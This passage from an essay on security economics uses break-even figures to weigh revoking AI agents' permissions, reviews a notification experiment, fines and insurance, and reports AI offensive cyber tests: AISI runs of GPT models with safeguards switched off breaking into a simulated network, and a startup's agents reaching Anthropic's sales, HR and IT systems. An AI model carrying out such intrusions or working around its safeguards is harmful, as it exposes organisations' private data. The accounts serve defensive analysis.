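Here is an example with made-up numbers. An agent has permission to open a folder of customer contracts, and nobody is sure whether the agent needs it. Reviewing the permission costs $100, and there is a 5% chance that removing it breaks something, which would cost $10,000. Reviewing and removing it therefore costs $600 on average. If the company leaves the permission in place, it will look at it again in a year. A breach through the permission would cost $200,000, so the break-even probability is 600 / 200,000, or 0.3% a year. Removing the permission now saves money on average if the chance of a breach is higher than that. The table changes one assumption at a time.

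| Assumption changed | Average cost of removal | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $600 | 0.30% |
| The permission would stay for three years | $600 | 0.10% |
| A year of logs shows no use, so the chance of breakage is 0.5% | $150 | 0.075% |
| The agent runs payroll, and breakage would cost $200,000 | $10,100 | 5.05% |
| Customers bear three quarters of the loss | $600 | 1.20% |

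In every row except the third, most of the cost comes from the risk of breaking something, which also deters owners from revoking leaked keys. This suggests that good logs are more valuable than faster reviews.

Nobody knows the true probability for a given permission, but the company only has to judge whether it is above or below the 0.3% threshold. The probability could plausibly be higher for an agent that reads mail from strangers and can send replies, but is probably lower for one that only reads an internal calendar.

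The value of removing a permission depends on how much removal lowers the chance of a breach. If the agent can reach the same contracts through a second permission, removing the first barely lowers that chance. A company that reviews permissions one at a time could therefore have a sensible reason to keep each one, and end up keeping both.

The administrator who would do the work can also weigh the risks differently from the organization. If the work makes payroll fail, the administrator would get the blame at once, but they may have changed jobs by the time a breach happens.

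### What a warning letter changes

The studies of leaked keys had no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the clean-up came from their warnings. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020) ran a randomized experiment, reported in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*. They scanned about 1.3 million German websites and found that 12.7% used Google Analytics, a tool for counting visitors, without shortening visitors' internet addresses. A German court had ruled that this broke EU privacy law (the GDPR).

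The researchers randomly assigned the 4,594 owners of 4,754 of these sites to receive one of 18 kinds of message or, in the control group, nothing. The messages varied by medium (letter or email), sender (a private citizen, a university computer science group or a university law group) and description of the problem (a privacy problem, a violation of the GDPR, or a violation that could lead to a fine). The table gives the estimated share of owners who had fixed the problem about five weeks later, before any reminder.

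| Message | Fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Email | 34% |
| Letter | 44% |
| From the computer science group | 39% |
| From a citizen | 40% |
| From the law group | 45% |
| Privacy problem | 30% |
| Violation of the GDPR | 43% |
| Violation, with possible fines | 50% |

Calling the problem illegal raised the share of owners who acted by 13 percentage points, and mentioning fines raised it by nearly seven more. The sender mattered less, and only the difference between the law group and the computer scientists was statistically significant. Combinations of sender, medium and message made a bigger difference. 61% of owners acted after letters from the law group that mentioned fines, compared with 18% after emails from the computer scientists about privacy.

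After a reminder and another month, 56.6% of all notified owners had fixed the problem, compared with 9.2% of the control group. Every reminder letter from the law group mentioned fines by mistake, so the results from before the reminder are a better test of the wording. Threats may also work better in the first letter. Among owners who got a second letter from the law group, 45% acted if the first had also mentioned fines, but only about 30% did if it had been milder. Maass and colleagues suspect that some people recognized the letterhead and didn't read the new text.

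Seven months later, only 3.5% of the repaired sites had the problem again. Many owners may not have known about the problem, since 19.5% of survey respondents hadn't realized that their site used Google Analytics. More than a third of the owners who fixed the problem removed the tool altogether, which suggests they hadn't needed it much.

These rates are probably higher than a company could expect for agent permissions, because the researchers deliberately chose a problem that is easy to fix and that owners have no reason to leave alone. A quarter of the sites that became compliant did so within about three minutes of their owner's first check with a free testing tool. Revoking a key or a permission can break a live system, and a warning letter does not reduce that risk. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a company will get more permissions removed if its warnings name the rule being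 broken, come from someone with authority and include a way to check the result.

### Fines, insurance and product law

The experiment measured the effect of mentioning fines, and evidence on the effect of actual fines is much weaker. Other banks presumably noticed Capital One's $80 million penalty, but many of them would have reviewed their cloud systems after the breach anyway. In the break-even formula, a fine adds to the company's loss. If a breach in the example always brought a $200,000 fine, the threshold would fall from 0.30% to 0.15%. If regulators fined only one breached company in ten, it would fall only to 0.27%.

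A fine that follows a breach is as remote as the breach. A requirement has a more immediate effect when someone checks compliance before a breach happens. For example, US agencies, which faced no threat of a fine, met far more of their patching deadlines than other organizations did.

Insurers have an interest in prevention because they pay for the losses. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many began to require multifactor authentication before they would sell a company a cyber policy. They can enforce that requirement. In 2022 Travelers asked a US court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, saying the company had misstated its use of multifactor authentication. The company agreed to the cancellation.

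Insurers' requirements have plausibly spread multifactor authentication, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the fear of ransomware, which grew at the same time. Insurance can also weaken the incentive to act. A policy that pays three quarters of a loss changes the break-even probability as much as customers bearing three quarters of it would, unless the insurer charges careless organizations more. Like a government inspector, an insurer can't easily judge whether each agent needs its access.

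Product law puts the duty to secure a device on its manufacturer. Since April 29, 2024, internet-connected consumer devices sold in the UK must each have a unique default password that is not easily guessed, or have the buyer set one. Manufacturers must also say how to report flaws and how long they will provide security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

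In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers by trying a short list of default passwords, then used the devices to attack other people's websites. The devices' owners barely noticed, so they had no reason to change the passwords, which is Varian's $1 problem. A manufacturer can solve it cheaply for every buyer, so the logic of the UK law is sound. But there seems to be no published measurement of whether the law has reduced infections, and devices already in people's homes keep their old passwords. Manufacturers also sell the same models in many countries, so even a clear fall in UK infections would be hard to attribute to the law.

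### Cheaper attacks weaken the case for waiting

Waiting made sense in Böhme and Moore's model partly because many weaknesses were not worth an attacker's effort. AI is reducing that effort. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported tests of OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

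| Model | Runs that broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin also cites AISI's estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours for an older and easier network. At $100 an hour, that would cost $2,000.

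The test conditions favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public would not get the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The $168 pays only for using the model. A criminal would also have to avoid getting caught and turn the access into money. But even if only one attempt in 100 succeeded, the model would cost $16,800 per success, which is little compared with many ransom demands.

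Safeguards on the leading models may also delay attackers for only a limited time, because people can run open-weight models without safeguards. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind the leading models on AISI's older network. A test run cost about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for two of Anthropic's Claude models. These are costs per attempt, and no model completed a break-in at these prices.

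In the example with ten weaknesses, suppose cheaper attacks make five of them worth exploiting instead of two. Waiting then costs $200,000 in attacks and fixes, twice as much as fixing everything at the start. Waiting is now cheaper only if each attack causes less than $10,000 in losses, down from $40,000. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar conclusion about AISI's results in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), writing that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations."

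Real attacks have started to change too, though the evidence is recent. In early November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that attackers could now exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a large scale, but experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, though none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The attacks are still easy to detect, which helps companies that monitor their systems.

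An intrusion at Anthropic in October 2026 shows how quickly AI agents can get into a company's systems. The security startup Cathedral said its agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, HR and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). They got in through third-party software. The exposed data included meeting notes, pay and job offer details, and Slack messages, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026).

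Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion. It said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had cut off the access the same day, and that nobody had reached source code, the models or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic also said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its program for outside researchers, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*.

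Both accounts can be largely true. Anthropic's quick reaction limited the loss but didn't prevent it, because the agents had already read private data. A company with weaker monitoring would have learned about the weakness later or not at all. One intrusion by researchers also can't show how often criminals succeed at the same thing.

A company that waits for an attack and then fixes only part of the damage may also make the next attack cheaper. In tests described in RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one AI model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had made in an earlier attack. The owners who hid a leaked file without revoking the key face the same risk.

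Defenders can use the same models to find their own mistakes. In a two-week project, AISI searched a test version of its own research platform and fixed several problems, including one that let an intruder impersonate other users. But Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects attackers to benefit more for now. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Chismon began with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. For example, an administrator may need the finance department's consent to revoke a key, which an attacker can try without that consent.

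The break-even example suggests that AI could help defenders most by reducing the risk of breakage. If AI cut the cost of reviewing a permission from $100 to $5, the threshold would fall only from 0.30% to 0.25%, because the risk of breakage would remain. If it also worked out what depends on the permission, and so reduced the chance of breakage from 5% to 0.5%, the threshold would fall to about 0.03%.
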